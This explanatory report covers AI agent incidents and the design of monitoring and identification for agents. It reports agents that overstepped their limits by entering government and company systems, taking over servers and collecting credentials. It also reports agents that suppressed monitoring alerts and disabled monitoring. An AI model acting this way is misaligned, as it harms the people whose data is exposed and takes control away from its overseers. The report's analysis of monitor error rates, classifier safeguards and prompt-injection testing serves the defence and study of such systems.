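In June, the agent in Arora's example of a warning sign tried a second way into Australia's Medicare website. Australia learned of it from an email, according to Bot Mutiny. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced that OpenAI's agents had hacked into the Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia.

The sensitivity of the exposed data is disputed. California's complaint refers to unauthorised access to "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", but it doesn't name Medicare in that passage, and a statistics portal doesn't necessarily hold anyone's medical history. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the Australian material more cautiously, as non-public data from government websites.

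In June, agents took historical, non-public bushfire data from a New South Wales government site. OpenAI found this on 29 September, reviewed it for 48 hours and then told the state government and Australia's signals intelligence agency. It was the sixth Australian government site that the company had notified since September. Nearly all of the delay therefore came before anyone at OpenAI had looked at the relevant records.

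The sites could have noticed first, because they received the agents' requests. But an agent collecting statistics or old bushfire records may look much like a researcher to them, and only OpenAI had the agent's instructions.

### Searching 50 petabytes

OpenAI found the New South Wales case in a retrospective review of 50 petabytes of data, begun after the Hugging Face attack. The company has said the review will take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. At $500,000 a day, 100 days of review would cost $50 million, or about $1 per gigabyte.

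TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Some of these cases may not be serious. OpenAI says that some models used internet access in unintended ways or, in retrospect, lacked ideal restrictions, and it still considers the Hugging Face case the worst it has found.

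A second figure emerged in November. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. The figure can't be compared directly with the 100 organisations because one loss of control can affect several, as the Hugging Face attack did.

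In its suit against OpenAI, California alleges over 80 agent escapes and breaches, which it says is more than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28, which remains unconfirmed. California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has worked constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

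Even a complete search of the records might miss incidents that agents kept from being recorded. According to the Associated Press, the attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Outsiders will soon be able to check more of this. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models and systems. Depending on the assessment, the access can include monitoring systems, and Apollo will see flagged behaviours and records of interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold some material.

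### What the review means for people in the records

Records of an agent's actions often include the data it fetched. If an agent copied a staff list from someone's server, the list may now be in OpenAI's archive too. Inc. Russia reports that, according to California, some of the notified cases involved employees' personal data. Those employees had no say in whether OpenAI kept their data or for how long.

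The review then exposes the data again, to OpenAI's staff, to the AI models that help them and sometimes to outsiders. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. That access made their findings possible, but it also let more people read whatever the agents had collected.

Deleting the records early would have protected these people from further readers, but it would also have kept them from learning of the original access. At least 91 days passed before anyone discovered the agents' visit to the New South Wales site, so if OpenAI had deleted all records after 90 days, it would have lost the evidence before it looked.

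The review is still justified, because otherwise the affected organisations would remain uninformed, but reviewers don't need to read everything. They could pick out many suspicious sessions from a list of the addresses that agents contacted, with the times and the amounts of data transferred, and then read only those sessions. They would risk missing harm that took place on a permitted site.

### Who noticed first, and which incidents nobody knows about

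Hugging Face noticed its intruders within five days. The New South Wales case went unnoticed for three months or more, until OpenAI found it before the state government did. Much of the difference is probably due to how disruptive the agents were. At Hugging Face, they took over servers and collected credentials on a large scale, which a technology company has good reason to watch for.

Developers can see far more of what their agents do than the organisations those agents visit can, but these cases suggest that developers don't always check. OpenAI began its review only after the Hugging Face attack, so even the New South Wales discovery depended indirectly on an outsider. If the agents had drawn less attention at Hugging Face, the bushfire records might never have been discovered.

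The known incidents are therefore a biased sample. They overrepresent agents that caused a disturbance, such as those that crashed OpenAI's software service, and victims with good security teams. They also overrepresent developers that search their records and publish what they find. OpenAI's 80 cases may reflect worse control than at other companies, a more thorough search, or both, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. A review prompted by one attack is also likely to be best at finding similar attacks.

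The delays are also biased, because an early count misses incidents that take long to discover. Suppose ten incidents happen on the same day, and five are discovered after one week and five after 26 weeks. A count made after three months would include only the first five and give an average delay of one week, when the true average is 13.5 weeks. The delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason, and the autumn of 2026 may have had more incidents than have been discovered so far.

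Most of the documented cases also come from developers' own training and tests, often with safeguards reduced, so they are weak evidence of how often a customer's booking agent goes wrong. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can drop more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. But a small company that runs agents for its customers is unlikely to have 50 petabytes of records or $500,000 a day to spend searching them, and its incidents may go unnoticed.

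## Estimating false alarms before a monitor is switched on

OpenAI's incidents support monitoring more of what agents do, but examining more activity also produces more false alarms. Each one takes a reviewer's time and usually means that someone reads an innocent user's session. An operator can estimate the number of false alarms in advance from the monitor's recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that the monitor is meant to catch.

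### From three rates to precision

Suppose a deployer handles 10 million agent sessions a day, and the agent does something unauthorised in 1 in 10,000 of them. That makes 1,000 unauthorised sessions and 9,999,000 authorised ones. The monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

- It flags 95% of the unauthorised sessions, which is 950.
- It also flags 0.5% of the innocent sessions, which is 49,995.
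- Its precision is 950 ÷ 50,945, or 1.9%.

There are about 53 false alarms for every real case. Reviewing each flagged session for five minutes would take about 4,245 hours a day, which is full-time work for roughly 530 people.

The same calculation works for any monitor:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When the cases a monitor looks for are rare, better recall hardly improves precision. In this example, raising recall to 100% would lift precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, from 0.5% to roughly recall × base rate, which is 1 in 10,500 here.

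Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this argument to computer security. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the problem is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, credits the idea to Matthews and applies it to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent events raises 100 false alarms a day, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is about 2%. To reach 66%, it could wrongly flag only 1 in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be.

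The base rate is usually the least certain of the three numbers because many incidents go undiscovered, so it is sensible to try several values. The same monitor's precision is 16% if 1 in 1,000 sessions is unauthorised, and 0.2% if 1 in 100,000 is. Detecting agents of any kind on a website is easier in this respect, because the base rate is higher.

### Adding a second check

The deployer could run a second automated check on the 50,945 flagged sessions before anyone reads them. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent ones, 855 real cases and 500 innocent sessions remain. Precision rises to 63%, and review takes 113 hours a day instead of 4,245. Overall recall falls to 85.5% because the second check discards 95 real cases that the first one caught.

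These figures assume that the two checks err independently, so that an innocent session flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent session to be flagged by the second. That is often untrue, because some innocent behavior, such as a patient booking appointments for four relatives, looks unusual to almost any monitor. If the second check keeps 20% of the innocent sessions that reach it, 9,999 false alarms remain and precision is only 7.9%. In the worst case it keeps all of them, and precision drops to 1.7%, slightly below what the first check achieved alone.

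Shared misses are less harmful than shared false alarms. If the 50 cases that the first check misses are all among the 100 that the second would miss, the two together still catch 900 of the 1,000, or 90%. The number to measure before switching the monitor on is therefore the second check's false-positive rate on sessions the first has already flagged. Its rate on ordinary sessions can be badly misleading.

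Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives such figures for a real system. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow each risky action. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of innocent actions. A slower second stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage therefore kept blocking about 5% of the innocent actions that reached it and 89% of the dangerous ones. With those rates, the second check in the example would have a precision of about 26%, well short of 63%. Both stages run on the same input with nearly the same instructions, so they may well share some errors.

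### Setting the threshold

Most monitors score each session and send an alert when the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The table gives three invented settings for the first check, assuming a miss costs £500 and a false alarm costs £5.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Cost per day |
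|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 49,995 | 1.9% | £275,000 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.05% | 200 | 5,000 | 14% | £125,000 |
| High | 50% | 0.005% | 500 | 500 | 50% | £252,500 |

The medium threshold results in the least total harm from misses and false alarms. Moving from medium to low catches 150 more cases but adds about 45,000 false alarms, or 300 for each extra case. That is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 300 times as much harm as a false alarm.

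If the operator can turn the score into a probability *p* that a session is unauthorised, the rule for a single session is to flag it when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Here that is 5 ÷ 505, or about 1%. The operator is deciding about the sessions that only the low threshold flags, and just 0.3% of those alerts are real, so the low threshold does not pass. Across all its alerts, 1.9% are real, but that figure includes sessions that the higher threshold also flags.

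Which threshold is cheapest depends heavily on what the operator includes in the cost of a false alarm. If the operator counts only the reviewer's five minutes, at £12 an hour, a false alarm costs £1. The low threshold is then the cheapest, at £75,000 a day against £105,000 for the medium one, but it sends ten times as many innocent sessions to a reviewer. The intrusion harms those users even though it doesn't appear in the operator's accounts.

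Operators also have options between acting on every alert and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals when intruders are rare. Waiting for more evidence is sensible only when the agent's action can be undone, as with a wrong calendar entry.

### Why a laboratory rate may not hold

Precision measured on a test set is a poor guide to precision in live use, because developers often test a monitor on roughly equal numbers of good and bad cases. In a test with 1,000 unauthorised and 1,000 innocent sessions, the monitor in the example would flag 950 of the unauthorised sessions and 5 of the innocent ones, for a precision of 99.5%. With the same error rates, its precision on live traffic is 1.9%, because unauthorised sessions are much rarer there.

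The error rates may also change. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, that tested detectors on simulated traffic. Their recall fell sharply on new attacks, but their false alarms didn't rise correspondingly. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the innocent traffic. A monitor that has learned only a narrow range of normal behaviour does well in such a test, then raises alarms when real users do something new but harmless.

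In Anthropic's tests, the full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The two sets contain different kinds of misconduct, so the gap isn't due only to one set being synthetic and the other real. The real set is also so small that its roughly nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

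Anthropic's 0.4% false alarm rate is per action, and an agent may take many actions in a session. If the classifier checks 100 innocent actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the payroll company Gusto, a customer, reports that about 10% of its sessions include a blocked action, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

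An operator can get a better estimate of false alarms by running the monitor on live traffic for a week without acting on its alerts, and having reviewers judge a random sample of the alerts. Recall is much harder to check this way. In the example, only one unflagged session in about 199,000 is a miss, so reviewers could read thousands of innocent people's sessions without finding a miss. The practical alternative is to plant test cases, but these may not resemble real ones.

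### What a test without errors proves

A vendor may report that its monitor raised no false alarms at all in testing. How reassuring that is depends on the size of the test. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new procedure. They credit the formula to Hanley, describe the result as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, and apply it when *n* is above 30.

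A monitor with no false alarms in 1,000 innocent sessions could therefore still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms a day in the example. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the vendor needs 30,000 innocent sessions without a false alarm.

The trials must also be independent. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode against prompt-injection attacks, and Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Dividing three by 720 gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If only the scenarios count as separate trials, the upper limit is 4.2%.

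This limit is the highest rate that fits the test reasonably well, so it is a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper limits in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. An operator that treats 0.3% as the expected rate might hire hundreds of reviewers for alarms that never occur, or reject a good monitor. The paper recommends combining the test results with what is already known, such as the error rates of similar monitors.

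### When reviewers can't keep up

Security teams have faced this problem for years. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts from the security team of a US supercomputing centre. The team received an average of about 134,000 alerts a day in the first part of the study and 25,000 later. An automatic system dealt with nearly half of the later alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine.

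Only 0.01% of the later alerts belonged to successful attacks, and most of those probably came from a single break-in that set off 1,101 alerts. An analyst still took about three and a half hours from the first alert to recognise that attack. Despite their volume, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

Most of the other alerts weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. At least 27% concerned failed attacks, and 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly but the activity had an acceptable explanation. This may be why analysts disagree about how serious the problem is. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier interview study in which security staff complained about the volume of alerts but were not worried about false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) followed this up with their own interviews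 in *99% False Positives*, where a common view was that most so-called false positives are benign triggers. An alert about an agent that books at two clinics because the patient asked it to would also be a benign trigger.

People also stop looking carefully when nearly everything they see is harmless. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But the decline within a session is hard to explain by that alone.

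Trained analysts do better, at least when they know the exercise is about alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases built from the centre's real alarms. The analysts judged 83% correctly but gave the right reason only 39% of the time. If reviewers in the two-check example were right 83% of the time about both real and innocent sessions, they would dismiss about 145 of the 855 real sessions and wrongly confirm 85 of the 500 innocent ones. Overall recall would drop to 71%.

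More staff would help only up to a point. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout. They also note that judging an agent's decision takes knowledge of the field it works in as well as skill with alerts. A reviewer may need to know banking rules to tell a defensible refusal of a new client from a discriminatory one.

### What a false alarm means for the user

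If a false alarm in the booking example goes to a human reviewer, a stranger may spend five minutes looking at the patient's date of birth, her reason for seeing a dermatologist and her family's calendar. It makes little difference to her privacy whether the alert was an error or a benign trigger.

If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.5% gives someone who uses an agent once a day an 84% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. With the second check, the chance that a person opens one of that user's innocent sessions falls to about 1.8%, although software still examines the others. Errors will actually cluster, so the risk will be lower than this for most users, but the patient who books for four relatives may have her sessions read repeatedly.

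The effect of a false alarm depends on how the operator responds. In auto mode, it usually leads to one retry, in which the agent looks for another way to do the task. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If a deployer instead suspends accounts until someone has reviewed them, a false alarm does much more harm, because the patient could lose her appointment. If she asks why, the low score for explanations in the study by Moosmann and colleagues suggests that she may well get the wrong reason.

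In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. More than 90% of the flagged sessions had no such harm, though some of these may have contained lesser problems.

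## Having agents identify themselves

Websites would raise fewer false alarms if honest agents identified themselves, because the sites wouldn't have to infer what those visitors were from their behaviour. An agent can identify itself in several ways, which differ mainly in how easily others can impersonate it.

### From a name to a signature

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to put its name in the User-Agent string, but anyone can copy that string. Some websites also use the string to decide how to display a page. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent running in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, may therefore have reason to present itself as Chromium so that pages work.

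A deployer can also publish the network addresses its agents connect from. These are harder to fake than a name, but many deployers rent computers from a cloud platform, which can make it unclear whether an address belongs to the deployer or the platform. A deployer could buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. A published list also doesn't help identify an agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects from her home.

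Web Bot Auth replaces these claims with a cryptographic signature. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google have submitted their design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It is still a working draft. The August 2026 version expires on 7 February 2027, and the IETF had not endorsed the previous version.

### How Web Bot Auth works

If the booking agent used Web Bot Auth, its visit to the clinic's website would go like this:

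1. The deployer creates a pair of keys. The private key, which it keeps secret, makes signatures. The public key can check those signatures but can't make new ones.
2. The deployer publishes the public key in a list at a fixed address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign the clinic's domain name, the current time, an expiry time and the address of the key list. It sends the signature along with the request.
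4. The clinic's website, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles traffic for it, fetches the key list or uses a stored copy. It then checks the signature against the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed details or used a different private key.
5. The clinic decides what to do with visitors from that deployer. It can allow, limit or block them, as it might do with a network address today.

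The clinic and the deployer don't need any prior arrangement, which is the main advantage over giving every website a shared password.

A valid signature proves that the request came from somebody who holds a key published at that address, and lets the clinic recognise the same visitor next time. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and send correctly signed requests, then register another domain if the clinic blocks the first.

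The signature also doesn't have to cover an honest agent's whole request. At a minimum, it covers the clinic's domain name, but not the particular page or the contents of a form. Someone who obtained a signed request could therefore reuse the signature elsewhere on the clinic's site until it expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An agent can prevent this by signing more of the request and adding a number that it uses only once, but the draft doesn't require either. The signature alone may therefore not prove that the agent sent the patient's medication list.

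A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the draft has no way to revoke one. The deployer can remove the matching public key from its list, but sites will keep accepting the thief's signatures until their stored copies of the list expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

Most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major stress that a site learns nothing from a missing signature, since the visitor may be a person, an undeclared agent or a simple script. A clinic that treated unsigned visitors to its website as suspicious would suspect nearly all of its patients.

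### The person behind the agent

The clinic can tell from the signature whose agent made the booking but not which patient it was for, because the draft forbids tying a signing key to an individual. This rule is meant to stop anyone from using the keys to track people.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) argues that websites need to know more than which agent they are dealing with. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells its main example, a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. When one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove who ordered it, because it dealt only with Ezra. When a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

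Hosted agents create the same problem on a much larger scale. Websites used to recognise a customer by device, network address and browser, but thousands of people using the same hosted agent can look identical. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agents running on the user's own machine raise different questions and that Cloudflare treats them separately.

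Cloudflare's proposed solution is Trusted Agent Delegation, which it is developing with Tools for Humanity. Tools for Humanity runs World ID, a personhood credential, which is a digital proof that its holder is a real, distinct person. The proposal has four tiers of identification, and a website can ask for more when an action is riskier. At the clinic, they might work like this:

| Tier | What identifies the user | What the clinic could do | What it could link |
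|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | Allow or block the whole agent | Nothing, from the identifier |
| Session | A code for one session | Stop one session that goes wrong | Requests within that session |
| Account | A stable code from the deployer or a third party | Recognise or block one patient | That patient's repeat visits |
| Unique | A third-party identifier that stays the same everywhere | Recognise her even if she changes agents | Her visits here and on other sites |

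The session tier would be enough to stop an agent stuck in a loop. The clinic would need the account tier to deal with a patient who repeatedly books and doesn't turn up. Government IDs and World ID are examples of the unique tier, so Tools for Humanity has a commercial interest in how often websites ask for it.

The proposal also makes deployers responsible for their users. If a website reports a few abusive users, the deployer must act against them, much as email providers act on spam reports. Cloudflare plans to ask for evidence of such controls before it verifies an agent, but it has given no date. Trusted Agent Delegation is still a framework that agents cannot use. Rijo reports that a coalition is supposed to take well-defined problems to the IETF, but that its members are unnamed.

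Cloudflare has a related tool in early access that can show a website whether a personal agent made a login or sign-up request. The site can then block a single account by its Hashed User ID. A hash turns a name into a code that is always the same for that name and can't be turned back into it. With this, the bank could block one of Ezra's clients and keep serving the other three. The tool wouldn't help a clinic whose patients book without an account.

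Hashing a name doesn't make its owner anonymous, though. If the calculation uses only an email address, anyone with a list of addresses can compute the code for each one and look for a match. And if every website used the same calculation, the patient would have the same code everywhere. Each site could prevent both problems by adding its own secret to the calculation, as long as the secret didn't leak.

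### Poppy and permission to use an account

The Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) deals with agents that need to use a customer's account. Meta and Sierra, which makes AI for customer service, announced it on 6 October 2026 and released version 1.0 on 13 November.

Without such a standard, an agent often signs in with the customer's password and can then do everything the customer can. The login looks like an ordinary human one, and if an order goes wrong, the website's records point to the customer. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) calls this kind of login impersonation rather than delegation. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that Muse, the company's personal agent, can use stored passwords without seeing them. That protects the password, but the login still doesn't show whether the customer or the agent is using it.

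A visit under Poppy has four steps:

1. The agent reads a file that the company publishes at a fixed address on its website. The file lists the permissions an agent can request and the ways it can get things done, such as through web pages or by talking to the company's own agent.
2. The agent starts as a guest, which may be enough to check whether a product is in stock.
3. If the task needs an account, the customer signs in on the company's page or uses credentials that she has already set up with the agent. She chooses which permissions to grant.
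4. The company opens a session tied to the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the session's access code can't use it without the key.

In October, the customer could choose only between read-only and write access, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) from the independent tracker poppy.md. The example file in version 1.0 has separate permissions for seeing orders, for changing them, and for saved addresses, and it marks changes to orders as irreversible. A clinic could similarly let an agent book an appointment without letting it open the patient's medical file.

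The clinic's records would then show both the patient and the agent. Poppy wouldn't stop the agent from pasting her medication list into a free-text box, and neither clinic would learn about the booking at the other.

Sierra reports that every Shopify shop now publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse looks for one on every site it visits. But Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November and found files written for version 0.4, which agents that support only version 1.0 can't use. Signed approvals and payments tied to them are planned but not yet available. A shop can therefore record that a customer let an agent place orders, but Poppy doesn't yet give it signed proof that she approved a particular order, which is what Ezra's shop needed.

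Another project, Agent Name Service, aims to identify whose agent has arrived. Fullstory, a website analytics company, describes it as an identity standard based on DNS, the system computers use to look up domain names, and reports that the Linux Foundation has taken it on. Being able to look up an agent's name is useful only if the agent can also prove that the name is its own.

### Estonia's agent codes

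Estonia has tried to solve the same problem by law. Under a draft bill, a person could register an "agent code" that distinguishes her own actions in public and private information systems from those a program takes for her. A central database would show which agent acts for whom. The government dropped its initial idea of letting companies register agents and people register several, so each person could at first register only one, according to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*, which summarises reporting by the Estonian broadcaster ERR.

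Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argues that registration isn't enough and that agents need to be able to authenticate themselves and sign documents as securely as people can with the national ID card. He thinks that giving agents broad powers with weaker protection would make the whole system less secure.

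If a database listed a code for each person's agent, anyone who learned a code could claim to be that agent, just as anyone can copy the name in a User-Agent string. To prevent this, the agent would have to prove that it holds a secret. Web Bot Auth in its current form can't supply that proof for an individual's agent, because its keys must not be tied to a person.

An association of Estonian technology companies also objected, because the bill does not make clear who is liable when an agent submits data to the state. No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline, and only the State Chancellery supported it. As of late October, the government still planned to submit it to parliament in early November, though the responsible minister said it might still change.

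### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, before Muse existed, only seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed gave websites a way to check the agent's identity.

A more recent figure is much lower. Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) reports that Arkose Labs found personal agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time. Both results can be right, because Staufer and colleagues counted products, while Arkose's figure is for how often agents identify themselves in use. If the most popular agents don't identify themselves, Arkose's rate will be low even if many less popular ones do.

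Arkose sells tools for detecting undeclared agents, so it benefits from reporting that few agents declare themselves. Its count also depends on how accurately it detects them. Suppose it found 1,000 agent sessions, 30 of them declared. If 200 of the sessions were really people, the true rate would be 30 ÷ 800, or 3.75%. If it had missed 500 undeclared sessions, the rate would be 30 ÷ 1,500, or 2%. Even fairly large detection errors wouldn't change the conclusion that very few of these agents identified themselves on the sites Arkose examined. However, those sites belong to its customers and may not be typical of the web.

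The figure is from Arkose's third-quarter report, so it probably doesn't reflect Poppy 1.0. If Muse now uses Poppy wherever it can, the rate could rise quickly. Either way, only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

Deployers also have a reason not to identify their agents, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Amazon blocked Muse in September, and in October JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customers' accounts. Arkose's chief executive says agents are already changing how they identify themselves to avoid being blocked.

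### What if bad actors don't take part?

All the technical schemes are voluntary, and fraudsters have no reason to join under their real names. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

Having agents identify themselves can help detect fraudulent agents even if only honest agents do it. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 sessions: 500 from people, 480 from honest agents and 20 from fraudulent agents. Its fraud detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it catches 18 fraudulent sessions and raises 49 false alarms, a precision of 27%. If all the honest agents sign their requests and the shop exempts them from the check, false alarms drop to 25 and precision rises to 42%.

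At a disclosure rate of 3%, only 14 of the honest agents would sign. That would prevent less than one false alarm on average, so signing does little to improve detection until most honest agents do it. The calculation assumes that no fraudulent agent signs. If signing were enough to avoid the check, fraudsters would sign too, so a shop should exempt only agents with a good record and keep checking a sample of them.

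Cloudflare replies that honest agents gain by taking part, because sites that want them can let them in more easily. According to Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, its new directory, BotBase, is meant to cover all known bots and agents, including badly behaved ones, and those that abuse trust lose their verified status. Losing that status deters a company with a reputation to protect, but does little to stop someone who can start again under a new domain.

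Bryan Becker, the Cloudflare product director who presented Trusted Agent Delegation, also warns against making it too hard for agents that follow the rules to access websites. If they can't get in, he argues, "another agent will come along that just doesn't follow the rules" and people will use that one. The blocks by Amazon and JPMorgan Chase will test his prediction.

### Who decides which agents to trust

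Any website can check a signature, but it also has to decide whether to trust the signer. Few clinics will research hundreds of deployers, so most will probably rely on someone else's list of trusted ones.

Cloudflare has long vetted helpful bots, such as search crawlers, and it lists them in a directory. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare added a category of "signed agents" because bots now take direction from individual users as well as from their owners. The directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week.

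Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but criticises the list as centralised gatekeeping. An agent's operator must apply, follow Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive entries. A patient who runs her own agent to book two appointments a year could sign every request correctly and still never qualify for the list.

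Cloudflare's influence also extends beyond its list. Visa and Mastercard both base their agent payment schemes on Web Bot Auth, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). If a shop, its security provider and its payment firm all depend on the same judgement about an agent, a mistake in that judgement is hard to escape.

The designers can answer that the protocol is open. A deployer can publish its keys on its own website without asking Cloudflare, and anyone can set up a competing list. Cloudflare also recommends that most sites let verified agents in, and it is taking its wider proposals to the IETF. This is a good answer to the charge that Cloudflare controls the signatures, but not to the concern about its list. Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents and works with Cloudflare, compares a signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness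 depends on how many places accept it. If most large sites accept only agents that Cloudflare has verified, a small deployer gains little from publishing a key.

### How a stable code links a person's visits

Suppose the patient's agent shows the same code to a dermatology clinic, a pharmacy and a debt adviser. They can work out that these visits belong to one person without knowing her name. If the pharmacy has her name for a prescription and shares its records, the others can attach her name to everything they have stored under that code. Estonia's plan carries a similar risk, because private services could use the codes too. If the central database recorded every check, it would also reveal where a person's agent had been.

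The designers reply that websites don't have to ask for the higher tiers and that many tasks need no user identifier. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Cloudflare introduced an identity that people can assign to their agents, with an option to remain pseudonymous. Cloudflare also proposes anonymous credentials, which would let a website limit abuse from a shared agent platform without blocking the platform's honest users or learning who they are.

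These replies are convincing for limiting traffic, where a website only needs to know that a visitor hasn't exceeded her share. They are weaker for the tiers, because the website chooses which tier to require. A shop that profits from recognising its customers may ask for a stable code when a session code would do, and a patient who needs an appointment is unlikely to refuse a clinic that does the same.

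Anonymity also doesn't work for a disputed purchase, because somebody has to be able to find the buyer. The deployer could give each website a different code for the same customer and reveal who she is only if there is a dispute. It would have to keep a list matching codes to customers, but a hosted agent's deployer can already see which sites its users visit. Separate codes would therefore give others much less new information about her than a single code used on every site.

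## Detecting agents that do not identify themselves

Arkose Labs estimates that personal agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time. If that is right, a website has to detect the undeclared ones from what it can measure.

### What a website can measure

The clinic's server gets some evidence from the connection itself: the visitor's network address, the encryption methods the browser offers and their order, the headers (descriptive lines sent with each request) and the pauses between requests. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded such traits for six agents on a test website. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT labelled themselves as a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window. The open-source agent Browser Use usually did too, and 89% of its requests contained combinations of headers that a normal browser never sends.

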